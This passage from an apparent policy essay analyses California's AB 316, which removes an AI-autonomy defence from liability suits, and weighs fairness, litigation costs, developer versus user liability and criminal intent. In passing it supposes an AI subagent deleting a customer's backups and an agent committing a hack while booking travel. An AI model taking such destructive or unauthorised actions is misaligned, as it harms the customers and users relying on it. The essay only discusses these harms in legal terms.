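The Senate Judiciary Committee's main argument for AB 316 is that the threat of liability gives companies a reason to test and monitor their systems. An autonomy defence would weaken that reason and might even reward neglect, because a company that checked nothing could say that the subagent had acted alone, a defence it would lose by approving each deletion. Köbis and colleagues found that people cheated more when they could leave the details to a machine, so a legal excuse for leaving the details open seems especially unwise.

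Supporters also appeal to fairness. The California Initiative for Technology and Democracy told the committee that those who benefit from AI must accept its risks. The customer had no say in whether a subagent could delete the backups, while the company gave it that power to save money.

Opponents of AB 316 called it premature and predicted that it would stifle innovation and increase liability, according to a California Assembly analysis. The state's Senate Appropriations Committee also expected that removing a defence might help plaintiffs win and encourage more suits. It put the staff cost of a day in court at about $10,500, and noted that public agencies that use AI could face claims too. These predictions are hard to reconcile with the Judiciary Committee's remark that nobody had ever won with the defence. If the defence never worked, abolishing it should change few verdicts, though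 plaintiffs may be spared having to argue against it.

Du Bois-Pedain's point about unforeseeable harm supports a better objection to making developers pay regardless of fault. A developer that has already taken every sensible precaution can't respond to the threat of liability by taking more. But it can still release fewer systems, restrict what they can reach, or buy insurance and include the cost in its prices. If the developer doesn't bear the loss, the victim usually does, and the victim often could have done none of these things.

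That reply is much weaker for ordinary users. Someone who pays a small monthly fee for an agent to book holidays can't test the model and may not know what it can do. Making that person pay for a hack the agent commits while booking a trip would do little to prevent the next one. AB 316 treats developers and users alike, which is reasonable for a rule that only removes a bad excuse. A rule that imposes liability without fault needs to distinguish them by who could have prevented the harm or who can best absorb its cost, and the system's autonomy is a poor guide to either.

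Criminal liability needs a stronger justification than compensation does. An employer may have to pay for a driver's carelessness without having done anything wrong, and a developer could likewise have to pay for a hack without being to blame for it. If the senators want to punish a developer for what its model did, prosecutors should have to show what the developer itself intended, knew or recklessly ignored, not just that it was well placed to bear the cost.
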